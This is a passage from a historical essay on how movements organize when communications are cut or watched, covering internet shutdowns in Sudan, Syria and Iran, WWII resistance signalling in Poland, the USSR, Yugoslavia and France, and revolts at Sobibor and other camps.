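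Rydzak and colleagues examine Sudan in the most detail. The government blocked social media for 68 days, from December 2018 to February 2019, during protests against President Omar al-Bashir. The uprising lasted 113 days, with mass protests on all but 18. Three of the four largest surges came during the block. The share of protest events in the capital, Khartoum, rose from 11 percent in December to 30.5 percent in March, the opposite of the scattering that Hassanpour describes in Cairo. Rydzak and colleagues suggest that protests may gather again around the seat of power when a disruption lasts longer and a disciplined organization leads. In Khartoum, an association of 17 professional unions coordinated part of the protests. Activists also used VPNs to get around the block, which would have been impossible in a complete internet shutdown.

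Economists sometimes get around the timing problem by finding something that affects people's access to information but has no other connection to protest. *The Impact of Independent Media on Political Mobilization during the Arab Spring* (Angelini, Bertinelli and colleagues, 2024) uses undersea earthquakes, which can break nearby internet cables, and lightning, which disrupts wireless signals. Governments can't time either one to coincide with a protest. The study combines these events with survey answers from 6,092 people in Jordan, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, some interviewed in 2010 and others in 2016–17.

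On average, about 5 percent of people in a region said their most reliable news source was Al Jazeera or Al Arabiya, two Arab networks that those people's governments did not control. Increasing that share by about 4 percentage points raised the chance that someone had protested by about 4 points, from an average of 16 percent. This effect is surprisingly large, at roughly one extra protester for every extra person who trusted these networks most. Angelini and colleagues attribute it mainly to internet access, not television. But they measure the effect of having independent news over several years, and the later survey asked about protests in the previous three years, well after the uprisings of 2011. People who have followed independent news for years already know a good deal when a government cuts it off.

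Shandler (2018), in *Measuring the Political and Social Implications of Government-Initiated Cyber Shutdowns*, avoids the timing problem differently, by having the experimenter decide who loses the internet. Participants in a laboratory tried to complete tasks related to political participation, and those without simulated internet access were significantly less able to complete them than those with it. People in a laboratory can't hear a crowd outside or ask a neighbor where it is going, so the experiment probably overstates how much losing the internet would hinder them at home.

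These studies give little reason to think that a shutdown alone reliably stops a protest already under way. They provide much less evidence on whether people could start one during a shutdown, since most examine movements that began while the network still worked.

### Cutting a network or listening to it

A government that cuts off a network also loses the ability to monitor it. The political scientist Anita Gohdes has studied this trade-off in Syria, where an uprising against President Bashar al-Assad began in March 2011 and became a civil war. In an interview with the digital-rights group EFF (2015), she describes comparing nationwide internet outages with daily records of killings by the government up to September 2013. The government killed many more people immediately before and during the outages than on other days.

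To check for coincidence, Gohdes pretended that each outage had happened up to 30 days earlier or later, and the pattern disappeared. The increase also ended when the outages did, so the government was probably not reacting to protests that the outages had provoked. Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, has suggested that a failed American hacking attempt caused an outage in November 2012, but leaving that one out didn't change the result. Gohdes thinks the government timed the outages to help its offensives, because armed groups were using the internet to coordinate attacks and locate targets, but she does not claim that the outages caused the killing.

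Differences between regions are more informative about surveillance. In *Information Control & State Repression*, Gohdes (2014) used software to help sort about 60,000 records of deaths into targeted killings, such as executions after an arrest, and untargeted ones, such as deaths from shelling. From June 2013 to April 2014, about one killing in four was targeted in provinces with full internet access, and fewer than one in ten in provinces with none. Gohdes's explanation, in *Repression Technology* (2020), is that a government can use an open network to identify whom to arrest, but finds it harder to tell its opponents from everyone else after cutting the network.

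Territory could account for part of this difference. The government could arrest people in cities it held but could often only bomb rebel-held areas, where it also had less reason to provide internet. Gohdes also accepts that the government may have rewarded supporters with access. The CPH Tech Policy Brief, her 2024 summary of this research, adds that online surveillance mattered less where the government had people on the ground to gather intelligence.

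A government can also restrict internet access and monitor communications at the same time. In November 2019, Iran cut most people off from the outside world for about a week while its domestic network stayed up. Protesters could still use Iranian messaging apps, but these lacked end-to-end encryption, so the authorities could read the messages.

### Iran, January 2026

Shopkeepers in Tehran went on strike on December 28, 2025, over rising prices and the collapse of the currency, and protests against the government soon spread across the country. At first the authorities slowed the internet in particular places, including Tehran's Grand Bazaar and the streets around its universities. According to Filterwatch, which monitors Iranian internet policy, phones and VPNs often showed a connection even though almost no data got through. People may have wasted time trying to fix their own phones.

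Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, had called on Iranians to come out at 8 p.m. on January 8 and 9. Huge crowds did, and the main shutdown began at about 8 p.m. on January 8. IODA, a project at Georgia Tech, constantly sends signals to networks around the world to see which respond (IODA, *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, 2026). In Iran, the response fell to about 3 percent. By 10:15 p.m., traffic to and from the country was close to zero.

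This cut went further than the one in 2019. It also took down the domestic network, text messages, mobile calls and many landlines, and even the "white SIM cards" that give officials and loyalists unrestricted access. Filterwatch interprets this as a decision to contain information whatever the consequences. Project Ainita, an internet-freedom group that IODA cites, thought the government had acted hastily and disconnected more than it meant to. Some privileged users were soon back online. State-linked news agencies kept posting abroad, so fakes and official accounts of events circulated while witnesses were offline.

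People still came out in large numbers on January 9, the second evening of Pahlavi's call. They had learned the time before the shutdown, just as Leipzig's marchers had known to gather on Mondays. They could also hear their neighbors chanting. But security forces fired on crowds in many cities on both nights, and by about mid-January, mass street protests had largely stopped.

Nobody knows how many people the security forces killed. The Iranian government, which had reason to report a low number, gave a total of 3,117 dead, including members of its own forces. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, based in the United States, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February and was still checking thousands of others. Its confirmed count is a minimum, because the agency needs evidence of each death, and families and doctors had trouble sending it out. *Time* magazine reported that two senior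 officials at Iran's health ministry thought as many as 30,000 people might have died on January 8 and 9 alone. Iran International, an opposition television channel based in London, put the number above 36,000. These two highest figures rely on unnamed officials or on documents that outsiders can't check.

The authorities restored service in stages. Text messages returned on January 15 and 16, domestic apps by January 17, and Google Search on January 18. Most networks could reach the outside world again from January 27, but traffic on February 12 was only 58.9 percent of its earlier level. Under the new arrangement, which Filterwatch calls "blocked-by-default," the government approves particular services for the public and unrestricted access for particular people. Merchants in Tehran, for example, had to verify their identity in person, register their internet address and sign a pledge of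 good conduct. One channel linked to a grandson of Ayatollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, came back on January 13, the day the grandson publicly condemned the protests.

Some Iranians connected through smuggled Starlink satellite terminals, which are illegal in Iran. Owners shared their connections with neighbors and friends even though the authorities jammed the signals and searched for the dishes. Filterwatch estimates that terminals inside Iran connected thousands of people. Volunteers installed a messaging app that ran on domestic equipment, and hundreds of thousands used it, which suggests that parts of the domestic network stayed up or came back early. A few people found settings for getting around the block in comments under officially approved news articles. The users whom Filterwatch quotes mostly describe reaching family and friends, so we can't tell how much these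 connections helped anyone organize.

The next cut lasted much longer. On February 28, the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, and IODA's response rate fell to 3 percent again. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) describes the shutdown as still in force on its 59th day, in late April. This time, the public soon regained the domestic network and a few approved services. On April 14, the government introduced "Internet Pro," which gives state officials and authorized businesses unfiltered access. The shutdown was costing the economy an estimated 40 million dollars a day, and about ten million Iranians depend on the internet for their income. Selective access reduces that cost, but an opponent that didn't need a working economy could leave everything off. The wartime cut is a poor test of whether people can organize protests, because they were also sheltering from bombs.

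### Cassettes and mosques in 1979

In 1979, Iranians overthrew Pahlavi's father, the shah, without the internet. *Digital protest can spread quickly, yet still be easy to stop* (Askari, 2026) compares that revolution with the 2026 uprising. In the 1970s, the shah's opponents copied cassettes of Khomeini's speeches, met in mosques and passed news through the bazaars. The police could seize a cassette or arrest a preacher, but they could not stop all the copying at once. In 2026, a video could cross the country in minutes until the government closed a few internet gateways. After that, a protester in Shiraz knew what was happening on her own street, but not whether people in Tehran or Mashhad were still protesting. Askari considers this loss of common knowledge the main effect of the shutdown.

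During the revolution, Iranians could also work out the date of the next protest from mourning customs, without receiving a message. They traditionally commemorate the dead on the fortieth day, and in early 1978 ceremonies for protesters killed in one city became protests in others, where the police killed more people.

The comparison understates how much technology helped the old methods. Khomeini's supporters in France read his statements over the telephone to people in Tehran, who recorded and copied them, and Iranians listened to the BBC's Persian radio service. The shah's government was also less united, and its army finally declared itself neutral. Protesters in 2026 couldn't simply return to the mosques, because the state now appoints the leading preachers. They could still organize through bazaars and families, and the 2025 protests began in the bazaar.

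### The shutdown and the shooting

The shutdown and the worst killing in Iran began within hours of each other, so it's impossible to tell from January alone which of them drove protesters off the streets. In other protests, only one of the two happened, or both were less severe.

| Protests | Network | People killed | What happened to the protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January–February 2011 | Internet off for five days, mobile phones for part of that time | About 850 in 18 days | Grew until the president resigned |
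| Sudan, December 2018–April 2019 | Social media blocked for 68 days | Dozens | Continued until the army removed the president |
| Iran, November 2019 | Outside internet off for about a week | About 300 to 1,500, mostly within days | Ended in about a week |
| Iran, from September 2022 | Mobile internet off at night for about two weeks | More than 500 over several months | Continued for months |
| Iran, January 2026 | Nearly everything off for over a week, outside internet for almost 20 days | 3,117 to more than 36,000, mostly in two days | Largely ended within days |

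These outcomes fit how quickly security forces killed protesters better than how completely communications were cut. Egypt's shutdown was nearly total while it lasted, and the protests grew. Both times that Iranian protests ended quickly, security forces had shot hundreds or thousands of people within days. But there are only five cases, and both of those Iranian crackdowns also came with a nationwide shutdown. Egypt's army also refused to fire on the crowds, which may have mattered more than the shutdown.

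The two effects also overlap, because a shutdown can make it easier for security forces to shoot people. The CPH Tech Policy Brief concludes that Iran's 2019 shutdown helped hide the security forces' violence and frightened witnesses into keeping quiet even after the internet returned. In 2026, people who could not send out a video or learn which streets were dangerous were probably easier to kill, and the government could expect less immediate outrage abroad.

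Mass protests did not resume when most networks came back on January 27, which suggests that the killings and the mass arrests that followed did more than the shutdown to keep people at home. But many people still had restricted service, and the protests may have lost momentum by then. The next sizable protests came in late February, when students returned to their universities and could find one another on campus.

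## Histories of the Polish underground, the partisans and the French railway sabotage

Protesters in Leipzig and Iran gathered at times that everybody already knew. An organization that wants to choose or change the time of an action has to send orders. Several resistance movements of the Second World War sent them for years while the enemy ran the telephones, the post and the railways. These movements are unusually well documented because the occupiers lost the war and left files behind, so historians can often compare a movement's claims with what its enemy wrote at the time.

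### An army and a government in hiding

After Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in 1939, the Polish government went into exile and eventually settled in London. Its supporters at home built the Polish underground state, a secret government with its own army, courts, press and schools. A Government Delegate, in effect a deputy prime minister, ran the civil side. The Home Army, the military side, had around 400,000 members by 1944, many of whom kept their ordinary jobs. Underground courts sentenced informers to death.

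The Home Army had a normal military hierarchy, with headquarters in Warsaw, regional districts and smaller units below them. Couriers carried most orders on paper, in code. Many were young women, who attracted less suspicion from German patrols. A courier could leave a letter at an agreed shop or apartment for someone else to collect, so the two never had to meet. In June 1943 the Gestapo arrested the army's commander, Stefan Rowecki, but his deputy, Tadeusz Komorowski, took over and the organization kept working.

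Couriers to London had to cross several borders. Jan Karski left Warsaw at the beginning of October 1942 and reached London in late November, after traveling through Germany, France and Spain. Radio operators could send a short message the same day, but each transmission gave the Germans a chance to take bearings on the signal. German direction-finding teams located many stations, and operators often lost their equipment or were arrested or killed. The survivors kept messages short and moved often.

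From late 1942, a station called Świt ("Dawn") broadcast to Poles from a studio in England while claiming to be inside Poland. Stefan Korboński, who led the underground's civil resistance, radioed it daily news from Warsaw, and it reported local events so soon after they happened that listeners found the claim believable.

The occupiers had banned Poles from owning radios, so most people depended on the underground press for news. Its editors listened to foreign stations and printed what they heard. Over the war, the underground published more than a thousand titles, many of them short-lived. The Home Army's weekly, *Biuletyn Informacyjny*, printed more than 40,000 copies an issue at its peak, and readers passed them on. A newspaper could announce a boycott or the execution of an informer, and its readers knew that many others were reading the same thing. But it was too slow to carry orders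 for an attack the next day.

### Twenty-two hours in Warsaw

By late July 1944, the Red Army was approaching Warsaw. Home Army commanders wanted to take the capital from the Germans and hold it for a few days until the Soviets arrived, according to Poland's Institute of National Remembrance (2020). They hoped Stalin would then have to deal with a Polish government already in place. Until the second half of July, according to Wojtach's *Warsaw Uprising*, they had no intention of fighting in the city, and they were still sending weapons from Warsaw to units in the east that month.

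On July 27, the German governor ordered 100,000 residents to report to dig fortifications. Antoni Chruściel, the Home Army's commander in Warsaw, feared mass roundups of his fighters and ordered them to their assembly points. Komorowski canceled the mobilization the next day. The Germans apparently noticed the mobilization, because they wrote in their Ninth Army's log, which Wojtach quotes, that the Polish underground had put its troops on standby.

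On the morning of July 31, Komorowski's staff disagreed about when to start the rising, and he postponed the decision to a meeting at 6 p.m. At about 5 p.m., Chruściel arrived with a false report that Soviet tanks had broken into Praga, the part of Warsaw across the river. Before his chiefs of intelligence and communications arrived for the meeting, Komorowski ordered the rising to begin at 5 p.m. the next day. He then heard about a German counterattack on the Soviets but let the order stand. He had already called off one mobilization that week, and to stop this one, couriers with a cancellation would have had to overtake those carrying the order.

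Chruściel wrote his order at 7 p.m. It gave the day, the hour and the address of his headquarters, and told district commanders to confirm receipt. The Polish Press Agency's *73 yrs ago* says the order went out immediately, but the curfew began at 8 p.m., and couriers did not reach district commanders until between 7 and 9 the next morning. They reached commanders at the next level between 9 a.m. and 1:30 p.m., so some of these had less than four hours to alert their units. That afternoon, the number of messengers reached 6,000, about one for every five or six fighters.

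Chruściel wanted confirmations from his units, but he had set a fixed hour, and they were to attack whether or not their replies had reached him. This avoided the deadlock in the story of the two generals, where each waits for the other's confirmation and neither attacks. Chruściel chose 5 p.m. partly because fighters carrying weapons could hide among people going home from work.

By one estimate, 60 percent of the fighters were in place by 5 p.m. Wojtach writes that only 15 to 25 percent of 20,000 soldiers had usable weapons. If the fighters who turned up were armed at the same rate, between 9 and 15 percent of the Warsaw force was at its post and armed on time. This is a rough figure because sources disagree on the size of the force. The Institute of National Remembrance's *Warsaw Rising ’44* (2007) counts more than 30,000 Home Army soldiers on August 1. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's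 *Warsaw Polish Uprising* counts about 45,000 in the rising, a quarter of whom had access to weapons.

The secret got out before the rising began. In the Żoliborz district, fighters moving weapons ran into a German patrol at about 1:35 p.m., and shooting broke out early in at least seven other places. The German commandant put his garrison on alert at 4:30 p.m. Even so, couriers had started a rising of tens of thousands of people in under a day, despite an overnight curfew and a city full of German troops.

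Messengers could not supply reliable information about the Red Army. Home Army headquarters could reach London, about 900 miles away, but Wojtach notes that it had no contact with the Soviet troops a few miles off. At 4:10 a.m. on August 1, before district commanders had received Chruściel's order, the Soviet commander told his forces to regroup for defense. With a working link to the Soviets, the Poles might have learned of the regrouping in time, although Stalin had little interest in helping them.

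The Warsaw Uprising lasted 63 days. German troops soon held the ground between Polish-held districts, so messengers waded through the sewers, and some commanders across the city exchanged radio messages via London. *The Warsaw Uprising National Remembrance Day*, from Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau, estimates that 150,000 to 180,000 civilians and 16,000 to 18,000 Home Army fighters died. The Germans then expelled the remaining inhabitants and destroyed most of what was left of the city.

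### Soviet partisans in 1941

The Soviet government ordered partisan warfare, or irregular fighting behind enemy lines, a week after the German invasion of June 1941. *The War Behind The Front*, a chapter of a US Army history, describes what happened to one early partisan group in Belorussia (now Belarus). The chapter is especially useful because German troops captured two diaries by the group's officers.

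One of the most successful early partisan groups in Belorussia began with 23 employees of a cardboard factory, led by its director, Mihay Shmyrev. Local officials suggested that he form the group but gave him no weapons, so he got them from retreating soldiers. By the end of July, 14 of the original members had deserted. By late August the group had grown to 68, but another 38 had deserted or been expelled for cowardice. It had contact with only three other bands, all smaller. A later Soviet history credited it with 27 raids and 200 enemy dead in August and September, but neither the diaries nor German files support anything on that scale.

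A study of captured German files, which the CIA later released, concludes that the first wave of Soviet partisans was probably almost entirely lost. The front had moved so fast that for a long time nobody could connect the groups with one another or with the Red Army, and they had too few radios. The study also holds that the Communist Party and the secret police had planned partisan warfare before the German invasion. The US Army history doubts this because the German documents contain no direct evidence of it and Stalin had stopped most such planning after 1937.

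The underground party committees that were supposed to lead the partisans barely existed. In December 1941, Belorussia had committees in 2 of its 10 provinces and 15 of its more than 170 districts. Moscow called on civilians to fight, but according to the historian Kenneth Slepyan, it told local officials to recruit party members and activists because it did not consider ordinary civilians reliable enough. Tens of thousands of Red Army soldiers stranded behind German lines joined the partisans in 1942.

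The Germans had expected a short war and left few troops in the rear. The Department of the Army's *Rear Area Security in Russia* (1951), which former German generals wrote for the US Army, says that each security division covered 5,000 to 10,000 square miles. Even a division of 10,000 men would have had one or two soldiers per square mile. Many of the soldiers were older reservists, and some had captured weapons they hardly knew how to use. The generals had reason to blame their defeat on a lack of troops, but reports from the time contain the same complaint. In December 1941, the commander of the area behind Army Group Center wrote that his troops could barely guard the main installations and railways, with none left to hunt partisans.

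The partisans began to recover that winter, when the Red Army pushed the Germans back from Moscow and gaps opened in the front. One gap near Vitebsk was 20 miles wide. Wagons took weapons in through it and brought grain and recruits out. Soviet officers and trained organizers also went in. *The War Behind The Front* reports that partisan strength in that army's sector grew from 500 to almost 7,500 by the end of March.

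Some of the new recruits had little choice. In March 1942, a villager near Smolensk reported a neighbor as a partisan. That one report, followed by three weeks of interrogations, led the Germans to arrest 55 people, including nearly all the leaders of a network that covered several villages. The Germans concluded that the main motive for joining was terror, because the network's commander had threatened to kill anyone who hesitated. But they had tortured the prisoners and preferred not to see them as patriots, so their conclusion is poor evidence of why most partisans joined.

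### A central staff and a night of explosions

On May 30, 1942, Stalin's government created the Central Staff of the Partisan Movement under Panteleimon Ponomarenko, the party leader of Belorussia. The head of the secret police had blocked the idea for months because he wanted to run the partisans himself. The new staff depended on radio. By Soviet figures, about 30 percent of its registered detachments had radio contact in the summer of 1942, and almost 94 percent did by November 1943. Three special schools, one of them for radio operators, had opened in January 1942. Aircraft delivered people, explosives and batteries. According to the study of German files, this air link was the movement's most important requirement and at one point accounted for a quarter of Soviet air activity on the central front.

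Some problems remained under central control. For June 30, 1942, party records list 125,000 partisans, while the Central Staff's records list 60,000. The party may have been counting everyone it had ever recruited. Organizers also merged small groups into brigades of a thousand or more, which were easier to supervise but harder to hide. Ponomarenko later thought that the larger units had helped the Germans.

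Radio allowed Moscow to set one date for many units. Von Geldern's *Partisans in the Forest* reports that on July 14, 1943, the Soviet high command ordered partisans to begin a coordinated assault on the railways, which would have been impossible a year earlier. According to the Belarusian Great Patriotic War Museum, the Central Staff usually timed such operations for just before or during a Red Army offensive. The damage could therefore be useful even if the Germans repaired it within days.

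The main attack began on the night of August 2–3. The best readily available German figures come from *10,000 explosive attacks a night*, a post on Standing Well Back, a blog by a self-described amateur historian. The post reports that 10,900 charges were laid along the whole front that night and more than 8,000 exploded, but it does not name the German source for the 10,900 figure. In all of July, the Germans had reported at least 1,100 railway attacks.

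According to Soviet accounts, partisans broke 42,000 rails on the first night and about 215,000 by the middle of September. A charge at the joint between two rails can ruin both, so the 8,000 explosions that German officers recorded could account for about 16,000 rails. Units with quotas to fill may have exaggerated their counts, or German officers may have failed to record some of the damage. But even 8,000 explosions probably required thousands of people in scattered forest camps to act within hours of one another.

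A second operation, code-named Concert, ran from September 19 to early November. The Belarusian Encyclopedia's *Concert* (2025) says the planners aimed to blow up 140,000 rails in Belorussia. The partisans there claimed to have blown up about 90,000, according to Standing Well Back.

The effect of the explosions is harder to determine. According to an estimate cited in the blog, German rail movements fell by 35 to 40 percent during Concert. But crews can replace a rail quickly, and Ilya Starinov, the Soviet Union's leading sabotage expert, argued after the war that the partisans should have used their explosives to derail trains instead. Rail cutting was popular in Moscow, perhaps partly because it was easy to assign and count by radio.

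### Tito's own territory

In Yugoslavia, the communist partisans under Josip Broz Tito had much less outside help at first. Early in 1942, Tito's men waited night after night on a plateau in Montenegro for Soviet planes that never came. The partisans fought largely with weapons they had captured or found until the first British mission reached Tito's headquarters in May 1943.

The Yugoslav partisans already had an organization in the Communist Party. It had been illegal in Yugoslavia since the early 1920s, so its members were used to couriers, codes and false names long before the invasion of April 1941. At first, couriers carried most of the partisans' messages, with some help from telephones and radio. A secret party center kept operating even in occupied Belgrade, and Blagoje Nešković ran it in 1942 and 1943. *Narodnooslobodilački pokret u uslovima krize i oživljavanja*, a Serbian-language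 history of the movement in crisis and revival, reports one view that he kept the party in Serbia together with letters and couriers even though the police had infiltrated it, but notes that his role is disputed.

Tito's partisans differed from the Home Army mainly in that they governed openly wherever they could. In the autumn of 1941, they held the Serbian town of Užice and the surrounding countryside for about two months, and ran an arms factory and a newspaper there. After the Germans retook Užice, the partisans moved into the mountains of Bosnia. In the places they held, local committees collected food, ran schools and courts, and found recruits. Villagers could ask a committee in person what to do, so an order didn't need to pass through a chain of secret contacts. They could also see who was in charge, which made it much harder to pass off a false order.

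A disadvantage of holding territory is that the enemy can find it. In May 1944, German paratroopers landed at Drvar, the Bosnian town where Tito had his headquarters. German intelligence had located the headquarters partly from radio traffic. Tito escaped through the hills, but the attack disrupted his command, and he soon moved to a British-protected island.

By then the partisans were no longer on their own. When Italy surrendered in September 1943, many Yugoslav fighters armed themselves with its garrisons' weapons. A British report from the following month, in Papers Past's *Light on Position in Yugoslavia*, describes this and also mentions radio contact with Allied headquarters. The early years in Yugoslavia are still the best evidence that a large movement can grow with almost no supplies from abroad. But Tito had radio contact with Moscow for much of that time, and his enemies were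 divided among German, Italian and Bulgarian occupiers and several local forces that also fought one another.

### Phrases on the BBC

The French section of Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), which supported sabotage in occupied countries, parachuted its first radio operator, Georges Bégué, into France in May 1941. He quickly saw that exchanging messages by radio was dangerous for the person in France, and suggested that the BBC read out short phrases in its French broadcasts instead. Each phrase meant something only to the group that had agreed on it, and a listener gave nothing away by hearing it.

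The phrases could also prove that an agent was genuine. If a banker doubted that an agent asking for a loan represented London, the agent could invite him to make up a sentence. When the banker heard it on the BBC a few nights later, he knew that the agent was in touch with London.

Before the Normandy landings of June 6, 1944, the Allies and the French resistance prepared separate plans to sabotage different systems. Plan Vert covered the railways. Many of its saboteurs were railway workers who knew which track or equipment would be hardest to replace. Another plan covered telephone cables, which postal engineers could cut. Groups learned their targets in advance and listened to the BBC for a standby phrase, broadcast at the beginning of June, and an action phrase, broadcast on the evening of June 5.

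Each group could act without hearing from the others, and a cut line near Dijon was useful even if the group in Lyon had missed the broadcast. This made their task much easier than the two generals problem, in which a general who attacks alone is defeated. It also suited an organization of small, separate cells, because the members of one cell didn't need to know that another existed.

By a widely repeated count, saboteurs made 950 of 1,050 planned railway cuts on the first night of the landings. Standing Well Back gives a much lower figure, 486 attacks around that time. From March 1 to June 6, there were about 1,800 acts of sabotage, and Allied air forces bombed 2,400 rail targets. Rail traffic fell by 60 percent over the same period, but nobody can say exactly how much of the fall was due to saboteurs. Cutting telephone cables helped the Allies partly because it forced German units to use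 radio, which the Allies could intercept.

The Germans also listened to the BBC. They had learned that two lines from a poem by Paul Verlaine would announce the invasion, and on the evening of June 5 the intelligence staff of their Fifteenth Army heard the second line. The broadcast indicated roughly when the invasion would come, but not where. The Fifteenth Army went on alert, but the Seventh Army, which held the coast where the Allies landed, did not.

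The Allies had called out groups all over France at once to keep secret where they would land, so fighters in central and southern France came into the open weeks before any Allied soldier could reach them. On June 10, General Marie-Pierre Koenig, who commanded the French resistance forces from London, told them to hold back as far as possible, but many had already shown themselves. In July, German troops overran the Vercors plateau, near Grenoble, and killed several hundred fighters and about 200 civilians. A second message can't easily make people safe again once they have left home with a weapon. Komorowski had faced a similar problem in Warsaw, where he sent orders by courier instead of by transmitter.

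### Reprisals

When occupiers couldn't find the saboteurs, they killed people who lived nearby. In the French village of Ascq, SS troops shot 86 men in April 1944 after an explosion on the railway stopped their train. On June 10, soldiers of another SS division murdered more than 640 people at Oradour-sur-Glane. In Serbia, the German army ordered 100 hostages shot for every soldier killed, and in October 1941 it shot more than 2,000 people in the town of Kragujevac alone. In Belorussia, German forces burned down thousands of villages, often with the inhabitants inside. By one estimate, operations against partisans there killed about 345,000 people, most of them unarmed civilians.

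Reprisal killings divided resistance movements over how much to fight. After the shootings in Serbia, Draža Mihailović, the leader of the royalist Chetniks, largely avoided attacking the Germans and waited for an Allied landing, while Tito kept fighting. Poland's Home Army commanders also spent years preparing for a single uprising near the end of the war, partly to limit reprisals, though they approved many smaller attacks and assassinations in the meantime.

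Terror both reduced and increased the number of resisters. *The War Behind The Front* suggests that the SS killing squads of 1941 may have substantially reduced the number of people available for the underground, but von Geldern thinks that only German brutality gave the partisans and a wary population a common cause. Both can be true at different times, since people had a reason to obey while it could keep them out of trouble, but lost that reason once the Germans had burned their village.

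### What these movements depended on

All of these movements had outside help, but in different amounts. The French saboteurs needed London mainly to choose the night of their attacks. The Soviet partisans needed Moscow for both timing and explosives. The Home Army received only about 600 tons of supplies by air during the war, or roughly 1.5 kilograms per member, and built most of its organization without them. Outside help seems to have mattered more for timing attacks than for staying organized.

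Terrain mattered most to armed groups that lived together. The Soviet partisans were strongest in a nearly continuous belt of forest and swamp, where German troops kept to the roads. The partisans had little success in Latvia, mainly because most of the population opposed the Soviet regime. Warsaw had no forest, and the underground there hid among more than a million people.

People also watched who was winning. A German commander in the Fourth Army's rear area reported in February 1942 that the area had been almost free of partisans while Germany was victorious, but that the inhabitants were no longer so sure of German strength. Von Geldern similarly dates a surge in partisan morale to the Soviet victory at Stalingrad, a year later. Presumably some people joined because they hoped for liberation, and others because they expected the Soviet police to return and question them about what they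 had done in the war. In Granovetter's terms, both reasons would lower the number of neighbors who had to join before a person was willing to.

The Lithuanians who fought Soviet rule after 1944 had forests, couriers, secret printing presses and considerable local support. In February 1949, after years of travel and failed attempts, commanders from across the country met in a bunker under a farm and set up a single leadership. For most of the conflict, the partisans expected a war between the West and the Soviet Union, but no friendly army was approaching and almost nothing arrived by air. Once the war with Germany was over, the Soviet authorities had enough troops to search the forests. They also deported families and recruited informers. About 20,000 partisans died, and organized fighting was over by 1953.

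## Testimony from uprisings in ghettos, camps and prisons

Some prisoners in ghettos and camps organized revolts even though their captors controlled their food, movement and living quarters and could kill anyone at will. The Lithuanian partisans, by contrast, could at least choose where to sleep and whom to ask for food.

Historians know about these revolts mainly from survivors' testimony, the postwar trials of guards, and papers that prisoners buried. Survivors can explain what the planners intended, but many testified years later and can't have remembered every conversation they quote. Guards on trial played down their own crimes, but had less reason to lie about the order of events. The buried papers date from the time of the events. Gutman's *The Genesis of the Resistance in the Warsaw Ghetto* relies on a secret archive that Jews compiled in the ghetto, the daily record of Jürgen Stroop,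 the SS general who crushed the uprising, and the Polish underground press.

The largest gap in the testimony concerns groups with no survivors. Two Jewish organizations fought in Warsaw. Lehnstaedt (2025) explains in *The Forgotten Resistance* that no one who defended the smaller one's main position lived to describe it. Its political heirs later filled the gap with myths, including an invented commander.

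### Sobibor, October 14, 1943

At Sobibor, a killing center in German-occupied Poland, the SS murdered most people soon after they arrived and kept about 600 prisoners to do the camp's work. These prisoners had no contact with the outside, but new arrivals brought news. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Planning the Revolt in Sobibor*, 40 Jews who came in April 1943 told them about the Warsaw ghetto uprising. That summer, prisoners sorting victims' clothes found notes from the last workers at Bełżec, another killing center. The Germans had promised those workers jobs in Germany, then shot them at Sobibor.

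As fewer trains arrived at Sobibor, prisoners began to fear that the SS would close the camp and kill them too. Leon Feldhendler and other Polish Jews formed an escape committee, but the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Sobibor Uprising* says they made little progress because none had military experience.

On September 23, a train from Minsk brought Alexander Pechersky, a Jewish lieutenant in the Red Army, to Sobibor. The SS picked him and about 80 other men for construction work. In *The Sobibor Uprising*, Pechersky recalls that within a week Feldhendler, whom he calls Baruch, asked him to take command. Twice in those first days, other prisoners wanted to rush the fence at once. Pechersky talked them out of it because the SS would have killed everyone left behind. He also considered a 35-meter tunnel under the minefield, but doubted that 600 people could crawl through it in one night without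 quarreling over who went first.

On October 12, nine people met in the carpentry workshop while others kept watch outside. They agreed to bring in Brzacki, a kapo (a prisoner the SS had put in charge of others), who had guessed from the mood in the barracks that Pechersky was planning an escape. Including him was risky, but kapos could walk between most parts of the camp without arousing suspicion. Pechersky then explained his plan and told everyone not to mention it even to a wife or brother. Dozens of prisoners received knives or axes the night before the revolt, but only the leaders knew exactly when and how it would happen.

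Prisoners made the SS men's suits and boots, so the plotters planned to invite officers to fittings a few minutes apart and kill them one at a time with axes. They chose a day when the commandant and several senior officers were away. Pechersky had gone to the guards' barracks to repair doors and found the rifles there unloaded, because guards received ammunition only while on duty.

The killings began at about 4 p.m., and prisoners cut the telephone line to the guards' headquarters. But an SS man had taken Brzacki away two hours earlier, so another kapo had to escort the attackers to the second part of the camp. Karl Frenzel, the most dangerous officer still there, never came to inspect the cabinets where men were waiting to kill him. Then a prisoner killed an SS man in the garage, where others would soon find the body, and the leaders decided to give the signal.

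The prisoners were supposed to march to the gate in columns, as if going to work. Secrecy had protected the plot all afternoon, but it also meant that most of the prisoners, hundreds of people, didn't know the plan and couldn't follow it. Once they realized what was happening, they surged forward. The attack on the armory failed, and people ran for the forest through gunfire and mines.

According to the museum, the prisoners killed 11 SS men, and nearly 300 people escaped. Search parties caught and killed at least 100 of them within days, and about 50 survived the war. By the end of the next day, the SS had shot everyone still in the camp. Smithsonian magazine's *These Jewish Prisoners Revolted Against the Nazis* counts 58 survivors of Sobibor, including some who had escaped before the revolt.

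Accounts differ on some details. The museum says the attackers were to put on dead officers' uniforms, which Pechersky doesn't mention. But a German police report from the following day also records about 300 escapees, so the main outline doesn't depend on his memory.

### Treblinka, Auschwitz and Warsaw

| Revolt | Planning | Weapons | Outside contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw ghetto, April 19–May 16, 1943 | About nine months | Pistols, grenades, gasoline bombs, a few rifles and machine guns | Couriers and the Polish underground | Germans killed or deported most of about 50,000 people; several dozen fighters escaped |
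| Treblinka, August 2, 1943 | Several months | Axes, picks, some stolen firearms | News from new arrivals, bribed guards | About 200 escaped; fewer than 100 survived the war |
| Sobibor, October 14, 1943 | Three weeks for the final plan | Knives, axes, a few captured guns | News from new arrivals | Close to 300 escaped; about 50 survived the war |
| Auschwitz-Birkenau, October 7, 1944 | Many months | Axes, hammers, stones, homemade grenades | The wider camp underground, which was in touch with Polish resisters | About 450 prisoners and 3 SS men died; one crematorium burned |

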